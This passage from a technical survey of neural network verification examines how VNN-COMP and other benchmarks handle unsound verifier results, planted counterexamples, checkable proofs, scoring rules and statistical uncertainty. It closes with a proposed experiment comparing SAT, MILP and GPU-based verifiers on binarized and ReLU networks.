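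These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are very different failures. A false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, whereas anyone who runs the network on an invalid counterexample will notice the error. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, and the competition accepted none of the tool's counterexamples.

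NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, could be wrong unsat answers or faulty counterexamples. The two best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the benchmark's 1,080 queries. NeuralSAT had 573 counterexamples accepted, and adding the 86 errors gives 659, which is close to 662, so the errors are probably all on queries that do have a counterexample. If NeuralSAT returned unsat on them, it wrongly declared 8% of the benchmark's queries safe. If it returned sat with a faulty counterexample, its verdicts were still right. Publishing separate counts would show how many errors were of each kind.

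The counts of wrong answers can also be too low, because the organisers discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox bases its unsat answers on sampling, and it received credit for 204 of them. These probably include the one query in the image-generation benchmark that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

### Two hundred proofs that the rules could not check

The largest unresolved disagreement of 2026 was on a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. The benchmark has 200 robustness properties on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255, each with a 100-second time limit. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 hold, while the other tools proved far fewer.

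| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 0 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 |

The competition's rules gave no way to tell whether the 77 proofs that separate ACT from α,β-CROWN were correct. The competition accepts an unsat answer unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool did. Tools were unlikely to find one, because the α,β-CROWN team had built the benchmark from images on which a strong attack with 1,000 random starts had failed. According to its description, the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

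Ladner and colleagues do not explain the difference. ACT may have a method that suits transformers particularly well, or it may have a bug. Its results on other benchmarks don't help much in deciding which. On CIFAR-100, for example, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but those networks have a different structure.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes a similar case from 2023. Marabou reported proofs for every query in that year's vision-transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used. This isn't evidence against ACT, which is a different tool, but it shows that a verifier can get a perfect score on such a benchmark with unsound results and without breaking any rule.

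A valid counterexample to any of the 200 properties would refute ACT's result, and a checkable proof of each would confirm it. An easier test would be to run ACT on other transformers with known counterexamples. If ACT verified a property despite a known counterexample, that would reveal a bug, but finding no such errors would not confirm its result on the original 200.

### Benchmarks with known answers

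SAT ReLU avoids this problem because its answers are known in advance. It is also sensitive to rounding, since a correct counterexample lies exactly on the boundary, with $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. A tiny error in a computed bound could exclude a real solution, and an attack could return an input that only nearly meets both conditions. Either might explain why all of SuperSimple's errors occurred on this benchmark.

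SoundnessBench uses networks that look more like ordinary classifiers and plants counterexamples in them. Zhou and colleagues started with random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and randomly assigned one of two labels to each. For half of these inputs, they chose a random point near a corner of the permitted box and trained the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the box correctly. These two goals conflict, so they aimed for the wrong label's score to exceed the correct label's by only about 0.01. They also reused the attack points from the last 300 rounds so that the network wouldn't forget them.

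Finally, they removed any planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every answer is sat.

Hiding the counterexample matters because most verifiers try an attack before attempting a proof. If the attack succeeds, the tool stops, and any bug in its proof method goes undetected. If the attack fails and the tool then reports unsat, that answer must be wrong, because a counterexample exists. The next table counts these false proofs for the five networks where they occurred. The counts for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are from their neuron-splitting mode.

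| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou (2023) | Marabou (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 9 | unsupported |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 10 | unsupported |

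α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and it silently returned wrong bounds when this was not so. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Two tools that agree may therefore share a mistake, and SuperSimple uses this library too.

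VNN-COMP has since adopted SoundnessBench in a different form. In 2025, every query had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). That makes false proofs easy to spot, but a developer who knows this could have a tool avoid answering unsat. The 2026 version appears to mix queries with and without counterexamples. Five tools proved exactly 14 of its 60 properties, which suggests that the other 46 queries have counterexamples.

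α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so most of them no longer stay hidden from the best tools. The benchmark therefore tests those tools' proof methods less than it used to. New planted counterexamples would help, as would an extra run with the attacks switched off.

Comparing results with known answers also exposed errors in software verifiers. On the floating-point programs of Manino, Farias and colleagues, about one in five of the verifiers' definite answers was wrong.

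For small BNNs, a benchmark can find the correct answers by brute force. If only 20 pixels may change, each between two levels, there are about a million permitted images, and a computer can run the BNN on all of them. Comparing the verifier's answers with these results would test every step from reading the network to giving the final answer.

Some checks don't require known answers. A tool that proves robustness at one radius must not report a counterexample for the same image at a smaller radius. Its intermediate bounds must also contain the values that occur in real runs of the network. In the toy network from the background section, $p = 1$ and $q = 2$ give $h = 2$, so a tool that gives $h$ an upper bound of 1.5 has a bug, even if its final verdict is correct. ACT includes a check of this kind.

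### Proofs that a small program can check

These tests can expose a faulty verifier, but they can't show that a particular unsat answer is right. A SAT solver can show this by writing a proof, which lists the clauses that led to the contradiction. A separate checker then confirms that each clause follows from earlier ones. The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

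Yang and colleagues give a seven-step proof for the small BNN formula from the background section, in which the neuron's output is false.

| Step | New clause | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not $x_1$ or not $x_3$ | at most one of the neuron's terms $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ may be true |
| 2 | $x_2$ or not $x_3$ | same reason |
| 3 | not $x_3$ | if $x_3$ were true, steps 1 and 2 would break the given clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" |
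| 4 | not $x_1$ | step 3 and the given clause "not $x_1$ or $x_3$" |
| 5 | not $x_2$ | step 4 and the given clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" |
| 6 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$ | if all three were false, an even number of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $\neg x_3$ would be true |
| 7 | contradiction | steps 3, 4 and 5 break step 6 |

Steps 1 and 2 come directly from the neuron, and standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no rule for such steps. Yang and colleagues added one, along with a checker that they formally verified down to its machine code. They tested it on the 125 unsat queries described earlier. The table adds the number of checked proofs and the PAR-2 scores in seconds.

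| Solver | Queries solved | Proofs checked | PAR-2, solving | PAR-2, solving and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 | 16 | 60 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 | 72 | 1,068 |
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 | 478 | 874 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved every query, so its first score is its mean solving time. The combined score seems to count 2,000 seconds for the one proof that wasn't checked in time. Without that penalty, solving and checking together averaged about 44 seconds per query, so checking probably took longer than solving.

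The proofs also exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the signs of the neuron's inputs but did not update the records it used to track them, which led to wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

However, the proof covers only the formula. If the program that translates the network into a formula gets an integer bound wrong, the solver can produce a valid proof about a different network. So SAT-based tools still need tests with known answers, such as the brute-force queries above.

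### Proofs for real-valued networks

A proof for a ReLU network has to cover arithmetic as well as logic. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They used Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, so those numbers serve as the proof.

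The toy network shows how this works. Its output is $y = -g + h - 1$, and the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 0. The verifier splits on $h$. If $h$ is inactive, then $y = -g - 1$, and adding $g \ge 0$ gives $y \le -1$. If $h$ is active, then

$$y = p + q - 2 - g.$$

A ReLU's output is never below its input, so $g \ge -0.5p + 0.5q + 1$. Adding this inequality once, $p \le 1$ one and a half times and $q \le 2$ half a time gives

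$$y \le 1.5 + 1 - 3 = -0.5.$$

The proof consists of the split and the multipliers for each case. A checker has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right, which it can do with exact fractions. But the proof grows as the search adds cases, because each case needs its own multipliers.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and report that it produced proofs in almost all cases and slowed Marabou only slightly. Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs are specific to one verifier and can't test the others. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer address this with a proof format that several verifiers can use, based on the tree of active and inactive neurons that a search explores.

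In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that no fully verified proof checker existed for ordinary network verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name requiring unsat proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Even if proofs were required, a proof in exact arithmetic would not cover the deployed program's rounding errors.

### Should proof time count?

The choice can change how the tools rank. In the table of BNN solvers, RoundingSat solved 46 more queries than CaDiCaL but had ten fewer checked proofs. Writing proofs can also slow a solver down before any checking starts. Yang and colleagues had to switch off some of CryptoMiniSat-BNN's simplification techniques because their proof format couldn't express them.

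Every tool should run without proofs if the aim is to compare search methods. To measure how long it takes to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the verifier, the benchmark should include the time to write and check the proof, and count an unsat answer without a checked proof as unsolved. CryptoMiniSat-BNN would then need about 44 seconds per query instead of 16.

It would be unfair to compare CryptoMiniSat-BNN's 44 seconds with the time α,β-CROWN takes to give an unsat answer without a proof. The SAT-based tool would look slower only because it also supplied a proof. A paper can avoid this by listing solving time, checking time and the number of checked proofs in separate columns.

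## How should thousands of runs be turned into a ranking?

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries and 13 tools. To rank the tools, the organisers had to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer and how much weight to give each benchmark, and those choices affect the ranking.

### Points and penalties

A tool gets 10 points for every correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for every answer the organisers count as incorrect, and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". Ladner and colleagues then scale the points within each benchmark:

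$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{tool's points}}{\text{best tool's points}}.$$

A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum over the 24 benchmarks, so the maximum is 2,400. Because every benchmark carries the same weight, one answer counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one.

| Benchmark | Queries | Best tool's points | Gain from one correct answer | Loss from one wrong answer |
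|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 12 | 120 | 8.3 | 125 |
| Traffic-sign BNNs | 45 | 360 | 2.8 | 41.7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 1,860 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

One correct answer on cersyve is worth as much as 90 on safeNLP. Counting every query equally instead would make safeNLP 32% of the result. The choice of method affects the middle of the ranking. Bright solved 2,048 queries, more than NNV (1,991) or CORA (1,776), but it finished seventh, behind both. It took part in only 11 benchmarks, compared with 19 for NNV and 13 for CORA, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it skips.

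The penalty discourages guessing, since a tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. But because scores can't fall below zero, the penalty's effect is uneven. On cersyve, a single error cancelled all the credit nnenum earned for its three correct answers. On safeNLP, 65 errors were enough to reduce NeuralSAT's score to zero, so its other 21 errors didn't change the score.

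### How fragile a place can be

NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on safeNLP for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones. If the organisers had treated those 86 as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall, just ahead of PyRAT.

That result would in turn have depended on ACT, which finished tenth. ACT's 200 disputed proofs on the vision transformers set the maximum for that benchmark, which reduced every other tool's score. Without ACT, PyRAT would gain 21.9 points there and NeuralSAT 19.7.

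| Scenario | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 1,813.6 | 1,725.5 |
| NeuralSAT's 86 safeNLP errors count as unsolved | 1,813.6 | 1,814.7 |
| The same, without ACT in the competition | 1,835.5 | 1,834.4 |

In the last row, PyRAT's lead is smaller than the 2.8 points it earned for its only counterexample on the traffic-sign BNNs.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points, and 38.9 of those points came from finding 14 more counterexamples on those traffic-sign BNNs. The two tools tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

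The format of a verifier's results can affect its rank as much as its ability to verify. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2024, NeuralSAT came last with a score of 0, despite 489 accepted proofs. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the scoring had penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct results in an unexpected format. They added corrected results in an appendix.

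Anyone who publishes a ranking can check it for this kind of fragility by recomputing it with a smaller penalty, and then with one benchmark or one tool left out at a time. If two tools swap places, it is more honest to call them tied.

### The end of the time bonus

VNN-COMP used to reward speed. In 2022, the fastest tool on each solved query got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). The organisers subtracted start-up time, counted anything under one second as one second, and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

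Even this small bonus could rank a tool above one that solved more queries. With two tools and 100 queries, a tool that was fastest on 93 queries and failed on the other seven would have scored 1,116, while a slower tool that solved all 100 would have scored 1,107.

The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023 and raised the penalty to 150. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports the change but gives no reason. One plausible reason is that small time differences were hard to interpret, because the tools ran on different types of machine and the correction for start-up time was approximate.

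As a result, a VNN-COMP score now measures how many queries a tool settles within the time limit, not how fast it settles them. On the first collision-avoidance query in 2026, nnenum needed 0.99 seconds and NNV 98.3 seconds, and both earned 10 points. A claim that one verifier is a hundred times faster than another therefore can't be tested with the scores, but it can be tested with the times for individual queries, which the organisers still publish.

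### Reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows how many queries each tool solved and how quickly. Each tool has a curve that plots the times of its solved queries, ordered from fastest to slowest. If the curve passes through 100 queries at 20 seconds, the tool solved 100 queries in at most 20 seconds each. A curve extends further right if the tool solved more queries, and shorter times make it lower. Some authors plot cumulative time instead, so readers need to check the axis label.

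If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the time limit. König plots the same information with the axes swapped, and the curves for MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN cross on the MNIST networks with ReLU activations. MN-BaB solved more queries at short time limits, but α,β-CROWN had solved more after an hour.

A cactus plot doesn't show which queries each tool solved. On the ReluSplitter benchmark, NeuralSAT and ACT each solved 108 of 120 queries, so their curves end at the same count. But NeuralSAT found 84 proofs and 24 counterexamples, while ACT found 90 and 18. Each tool therefore solved at least six queries that the other didn't, and together they solved at least 114.

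A scatter plot compares two tools query by query. Each query is a point, with one tool's time on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are ties, and points along the edges are queries that only one tool solved within the time limit. The drawback is that comparing more than two tools requires several plots.

### Credit for queries that other tools miss

König uses two measures that take the other tools into account. Let $s(V)$ be the number of queries that at least one tool in the set $V$ solves. The marginal contribution of tool $v$ is the number of queries that would be lost without it:

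$$MC_v = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is an average over all the orders in which the tools could join the set. For each order, $v$ gets credit for the queries it solves that no earlier tool has solved. With $n$ tools there are $n!$ orders $\pi$, and if $V_v^{\pi}$ contains $v$ and the tools before it,

$$\phi_v = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(s(V_v^{\pi}) - s(V_v^{\pi} \setminus \{v\})\Big).$$

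Suppose three tools attempt ten queries. Tool A solves queries 1 to 8, tool B solves 1 to 7, and tool C solves 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The table gives each tool's credit for every joining order.

| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

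A shortcut is to split the credit for each query equally among the tools that solve it. Tool C gets a third of a point for each of queries 1 to 3 and a full point for each of queries 9 and 10, for a total of 3 points.

The marginal contributions are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, which would rank C first even though it solves the fewest queries. B scores 0 only because A is so similar. Without B, A's marginal contribution would have been 5. Marginal contributions could therefore easily mislead readers of a study with several SAT-based tools. In the test by Yang and colleagues, MiniSatCS and CryptoMiniSat-BNN both solved all 960 BNN queries, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, however badly other tools do, but a positive Shapley value.

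König found the same effect among three GPU-based verifiers on the MNIST networks with ReLU activations.

| Tool | Queries solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, but the other two tools together covered everything it solved. The pattern was different on CIFAR-10, where BaDNB came first with 2,332 queries, 250 of which neither of the others solved.

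Marabou also looks better by marginal contribution than by total queries solved. Over nine perturbation radii on MNIST, it solved 9,457 queries and VeriNet solved 15,800, but Marabou solved 784 that no other CPU-based tool did, compared with VeriNet's 411. Its advantage was mainly at the larger radii, so a study with one small radius would have missed it.

König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement each other, but combining them produced only modest gains. On CIFAR-10, running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 queries, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour. On MNIST, combining VeriNet and nnenum in the same way raised the total from 1,799 to 1,817. Some of the differences between verifiers also come from software support. For example, Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it couldn't read their input shape.

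The verifiers in VNN-COMP 2022 seem to complement each other less than those in the larger study. König's analysis found that α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU-based tools almost everywhere. On the convolutional and residual networks, however, Marabou solved 36 queries that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. Marabou still solved fewer queries in total, 122 against 312. König attributes the difference between the competition and the larger study mostly to the competition's smaller choice of networks, 17 instead of 79.

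### What 40 images can show

All these measures treat the queries as given, but a different random sample would have produced different numbers. Jia and Rinard used 40 images for the experiments that compare solvers and training methods. They certified 52% of those images on the small MNIST network trained with BinMask. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{40}} = 0.52 \pm 0.155.$$

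The network's certified accuracy on the whole test set could therefore plausibly be from 36.5% to 67.5%. About 380 images would reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points, and 10,000 would reduce it to about 1 point.

This formula fails when the rate is 0%, as it was for the network trained with ternary quantisation, because it gives a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb is to use $3/n$ as the upper limit instead, which is 7.5% here. The difference between the two networks is therefore far too large to be due to chance in which images Jia and Rinard picked.

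Mean solving times are even less certain when a few timeouts dominate them. Six of the 40 runs on the ternary network hit the one-hour limit, adding 540 seconds to the mean. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, puts the true timeout rate between 7% and 29%, so timeouts could add anything from about 250 to 1,050 seconds. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with BinMask's 0.002 seconds, but a twofold difference between two such means would be meaningless.

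### Several networks and the same queries

Neither testing more images nor Jia and Rinard's single run per setting can show how much a result depends on the random seed used in training. The solution is to train several networks with different seeds and treat each network as one observation. If five networks are each tested on 40 images, the 200 results are not independent tests of the training method, because the 40 results for each network come from the same weights.

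The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. If certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the 95% margin for its mean is about 5 points with three seeds, 2.5 with five and 1.4 with ten. In the 2020 comparison, the small CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 differed by only 1.3 points, so with one network on each side, retraining might reverse the order. Solvers that make random choices also need repeated runs, but these can't replace training with several seeds.

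Comparing verifiers on the same queries removes another source of noise. Suppose one tool solves 600 of 1,000 queries and another solves 580. The 20-query difference could easily be chance if they ran on different random samples. When both tools run on the same queries, we can judge the difference by counting the queries that only one of them solved.

| Solved only by the first tool | Solved only by the second tool | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the tools are equally good |
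|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | about 0.03% |
| 210 | 190 | about 34% |

The last column uses a sign test, which treats each query that only one tool solved as a coin toss. If all the tosses favour the same tool, there must be at least six for the probability of such agreement to fall below 5%. On the 125 unsat BNN queries, CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved two that RoundingSat didn't. Two tosses agree half the time, so its lead in solved queries is no evidence that it is better, though its threefold speed advantage may be. CaDiCaL missed 48 of the 125, which chance can't explain.

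The sign test assumes that the queries are independent, so it overstates the evidence if a benchmark repeats one image at several radii. The equivalent method for running times is to compute the ratio of the two tools' times for each query and report the median ratio with an interval. A timeout gives only a lower or upper limit on the ratio, but this is often enough to find the median.

Researchers can also pair results when the networks differ, as they must in a comparison between BNNs and ReLU networks. They can use the same test images for both networks and count the images certified only for the BNN and those certified only for the ReLU network. With several training seeds for each type, they can repeat this for many pairs of networks and check whether the same type usually has more certified images.

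## What would a fair comparison look like from start to finish?

The missing experiment would run a dedicated BNN solver, a MILP solver and a GPU-based verifier on the same networks. It needs one part to find the fastest verifier for a given BNN and another to find the best way to get a classifier with guarantees. Both parts can use the same set of 40 networks.

The networks use Jia and Rinard's small and large convolutional layouts, so the results can be compared with the published ones. Each layout is trained on MNIST for ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 for ε = 2/255, as a BNN and as a ReLU network, with five seeds each. These settings include the worst case for each side in the 2020 comparison, where the MILP verifier timed out most often on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and the BNNs lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The four tools are CryptoMiniSat-BNN, MiniSatCS, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN.

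### Part one: the same BNNs for every tool

Every tool gets the same 20 BNNs and the same allowed input levels. The SAT solvers receive cardinality constraints, Gurobi receives two inequalities per neuron, and α,β-CROWN's developers choose between the original sign functions and a ReLU translation.

The small layout has 4,804 hidden neurons on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10. The large one has 48,064 and 62,464, so its ReLU translation would need up to 125,000 ReLUs. Gurobi and α,β-CROWN may time out on nearly every query at that size, which would give only a lower limit on how much faster SAT is. The small layout is more likely to produce a usable ratio of solving times.

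These BNNs will have been trained to suit a SAT solver, which could bias the test. Jia and Rinard found that such training also helps other Boolean solvers. On the small CIFAR-10 layout, switching from ternary quantisation to BinMask made Z3 about 700 times faster, MiniSatCS 90 times and RoundingSat 4 times. Jia and Rinard did not test MILP or bound propagation, so part one should include one extra BNN per layout and dataset, trained with ternary quantisation and no penalty on high bounds.

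### Part two: equal effort on both sides

Part two uses all 40 networks and lets each side train as it likes on the same images. Jia and Rinard used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), so the comparison should allow it for both sides or for neither. Input rounding should also be allowed for both or neither.

The BNN results could be improved. Jia and Rinard also tested each network at radii it was not trained for. At the smaller radii, networks trained for larger radii did better than those trained for the smaller ones.

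| Task | Layout | Trained for the tested radius | Trained for a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | small | 89.29% | 90.24% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | large | 91.68% | 93.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | small | 26.13% | 32.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | large | 30.49% | 31.20% |

The percentages are certified accuracies. On the small CIFAR-10 layout, using an existing network would have raised certified accuracy by 6 points but lowered plain test accuracy by 9. Kaulen and colleagues include the training radius in their search space, and this experiment should too.

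After tuning, each side picks the setting with the highest certified accuracy on validation images and uses it to train five networks, each with a different seed. The plot shows each network's certified accuracy against the compute needed to train it once and verify 10,000 test images, estimated from the sampled queries. Networks from the tuning runs can fill in the rest of each side's Pareto front, marked as validation results.

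Including training time shrinks the ratios. If each network takes an hour to train, the verification times from 2020 for the large CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 give a total of 1,017 hours for the ReLU network and 1.5 hours for the BNN. The ratio is then about 680 instead of 2,090. With only 1,000 test images it would be about 100, so the number of images has to be fixed beforehand. The total excludes the tuning budget, which is the same for both sides and would only hide the difference.

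### The settings

- Seeds: five training seeds per combination, with each network treated as one observation, and repeat runs of MiniSatCS on 20 queries per network because it guesses at random.
- Queries: one random order of the test images per dataset, published before any verifier runs, from which each network gets the first 200 images it classifies correctly.
- Time limit: 120 seconds of wall-clock time per query for building and solving together, with each tool loading a network once and reporting its start-up time separately.
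- Machines: two rented machines of equal price, one running 32 single-core copies of the CPU-based tools with 8 GB of memory each, the other running α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor.
- Tuning: 100 GPU-hours of training per layout, dataset and format, and ten machine-hours per tool for solver settings, on pilot networks with other seeds.
- Answer checks: a run of the original network on every counterexample, a checked proof for CryptoMiniSat-BNN's unsat answers in a separate untimed run, and some small queries with answers known by brute force.
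- Analysis: PAR-2 scores for each network, the median ratio of running times with proofs and counterexamples kept apart, and a comparison of certified accuracy across seeds.

Sampling only correctly classified images gives a more precise estimate of certified accuracy from the same number of images. The estimate is then the network's test accuracy, known from all 10,000 images, times the share of the 200 queries proved. For a network with 45% test accuracy and half its queries proved, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 6 if the 200 images were drawn from the whole test set.

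### Which result would support which conclusion

The researchers should publish a table like this one before the first run. In part one, "beats" means a lower PAR-2 score on at least 15 of the 20 BNNs. If two tools were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

| Part | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One | CryptoMiniSat-BNN beats Gurobi and α,β-CROWN, with median time ratios of 100 or more | On BNNs, SAT is faster by about as much as the 2020 figures suggest |
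| One | It beats both, with a ratio below 100 | SAT suits BNNs best, but much of the 2020 speedup came from elsewhere |
| One | It fails to beat one of them | BNNs trained this way are easy for more than one kind of solver |
| One | It wins, but not on the four extra BNNs | The advantage may depend on the training as well as the solver |
| Two | BNNs are cheaper and within 2 points of the ReLU networks' certified accuracy | A BNN is a good choice for someone who needs a guarantee |
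| Two | BNNs are cheaper but more than 2 points behind | BNNs trade accuracy for speed |
| Two | BNNs are neither cheaper nor more accurate | Verification is no reason to binarize |

The outcome in the first row seems likely for proofs, because no general verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign BNNs. For counterexamples, the ratio could be small, because α,β-CROWN starts with an attack that may find them within seconds. In part two, either kind of network could do better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the BNNs will probably take less time to verify but have much lower verified accuracy, since even 32% is well below the 46% that the small ReLU network reached in 2018.

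### What it would cost

Running four tools on 40 networks, with 200 queries per network and a 120-second limit per query, takes at most 1,067 machine-hours. The maximum falls to 800 because the SAT solvers can't run on the ReLU networks, and running 32 copies at once on the CPU machine lowers it further.

| Tool | Networks | Runs | Hours, one run at a time | Hours on the machines above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
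| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 20 | 4,000 | 133 | 4 |
| MiniSatCS | 20 | 4,000 | 133 | 4 |
| Gurobi | 40 | 8,000 | 267 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 40 | 8,000 | 267 | 267 |
| Total | | 24,000 | 800 | 283 |

Training takes more compute time than verification. Eight combinations at 100 GPU-hours each take 800 GPU-hours. If a trial takes an hour, that is enough for only about 100 trials per combination, a third of what Kaulen and colleagues allowed. With the final training runs and the four extra BNNs, the whole experiment would occupy one GPU machine for up to seven weeks.

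If that is too much, the first step should be to shorten the time limit, provided a pilot run shows that most answers arrive early. A limit of 30 seconds would cut the 800 hours of verification to 200. The second step should be to reduce the number of queries, since using 100 per network would only widen the margin in the example above from 3 points to about 4. The third should be to drop the large layout from part two, which would save up to 400 hours of tuning. The five seeds should stay, because fewer networks would make it hard to tell a real difference between formats from luck in training.

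### Which parts already exist

Most of the software is public. Jia and Rinard's code covers training, encoding and MiniSatCS, though it dates from 2020 and may need work to run with current libraries. Yang and colleagues have added CryptoMiniSat-BNN to the open-source CryptoMiniSat project and released their proof checker. Their input format needs one line per neuron. The example neuron from the background section, with the terms $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$, a bound of 2 and the output $x_4$, is

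```
b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0
```

Someone would have to write a converter from Jia and Rinard's networks to this format. The hidden layers are straightforward to convert, but the output condition is harder because it compares two class scores. If an input has weight +1 for one class and −1 for the other, it counts twice in the difference. The proof checker stores each constraint's terms as a set of bits, which presumably cannot represent a repeated term. The converter could avoid the repetition by adding a second variable and two clauses that force it to equal the first.

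The Gurobi encoding and the ReLU translation would also need short programs.

Ladner and colleagues have published the VNN-COMP evaluation platform, which can be used to run the tools. It runs in a Docker container on a laboratory's own server and imitates a competition run, but it requires tools that read ONNX and VNN-LIB files, so the SAT solvers would need a wrapper. BenchExec can handle the CPU runs. According to Beyer and Strejček, each tool needs a small module that specifies how to start it and interpret its result. BenchExec measures whole runs, so if a tool loads a network once and answers 200 queries, the time for each query has to come from the tool's own log.

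The traffic-sign results suggest that BNN support in the general verifiers is the weakest part of the comparison, so the researchers should start by giving α,β-CROWN a few queries on a small BNN that CryptoMiniSat-BNN has already proved robust. If it can't prove any of them, they should find out why before running the full experiment.

### What would still be disputed

Someone has to tune the competing verifiers, and the software-verification competition SV-COMP has a workable procedure for this. Teams see their results during a training phase, fix bugs and resubmit, and the tasks are frozen about two weeks before that phase ends. The organisers also run tools whose developers have not entered them, but mark them as inactive and leave them out of the ranking. The same procedure could work for α,β-CROWN and the SAT solvers. Gurobi would be harder to tune this way, because its developers have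 little reason to care about a BNN benchmark, and whoever writes the encoding may not know how to get the best performance from the solver. Automated configuration would help with Gurobi's settings but not with a poor encoding.

The layouts are also a compromise. They are small by current standards, and part two can compare the two formats only at these sizes.

Finally, the cost axis depends on the price of a GPU hour. On VNN-COMP's equal-cost machines, 32 copies of a single-core solver can run at once, so each query can take 32 times as long as it would with α,β-CROWN for the same money. A lab that already owns GPUs would have different costs, and rental prices change. The paper should list CPU hours and GPU hours separately and recalculate the plot with the GPU price halved and doubled. If either change makes a different format cheaper, the experiment has not settled which one costs less.
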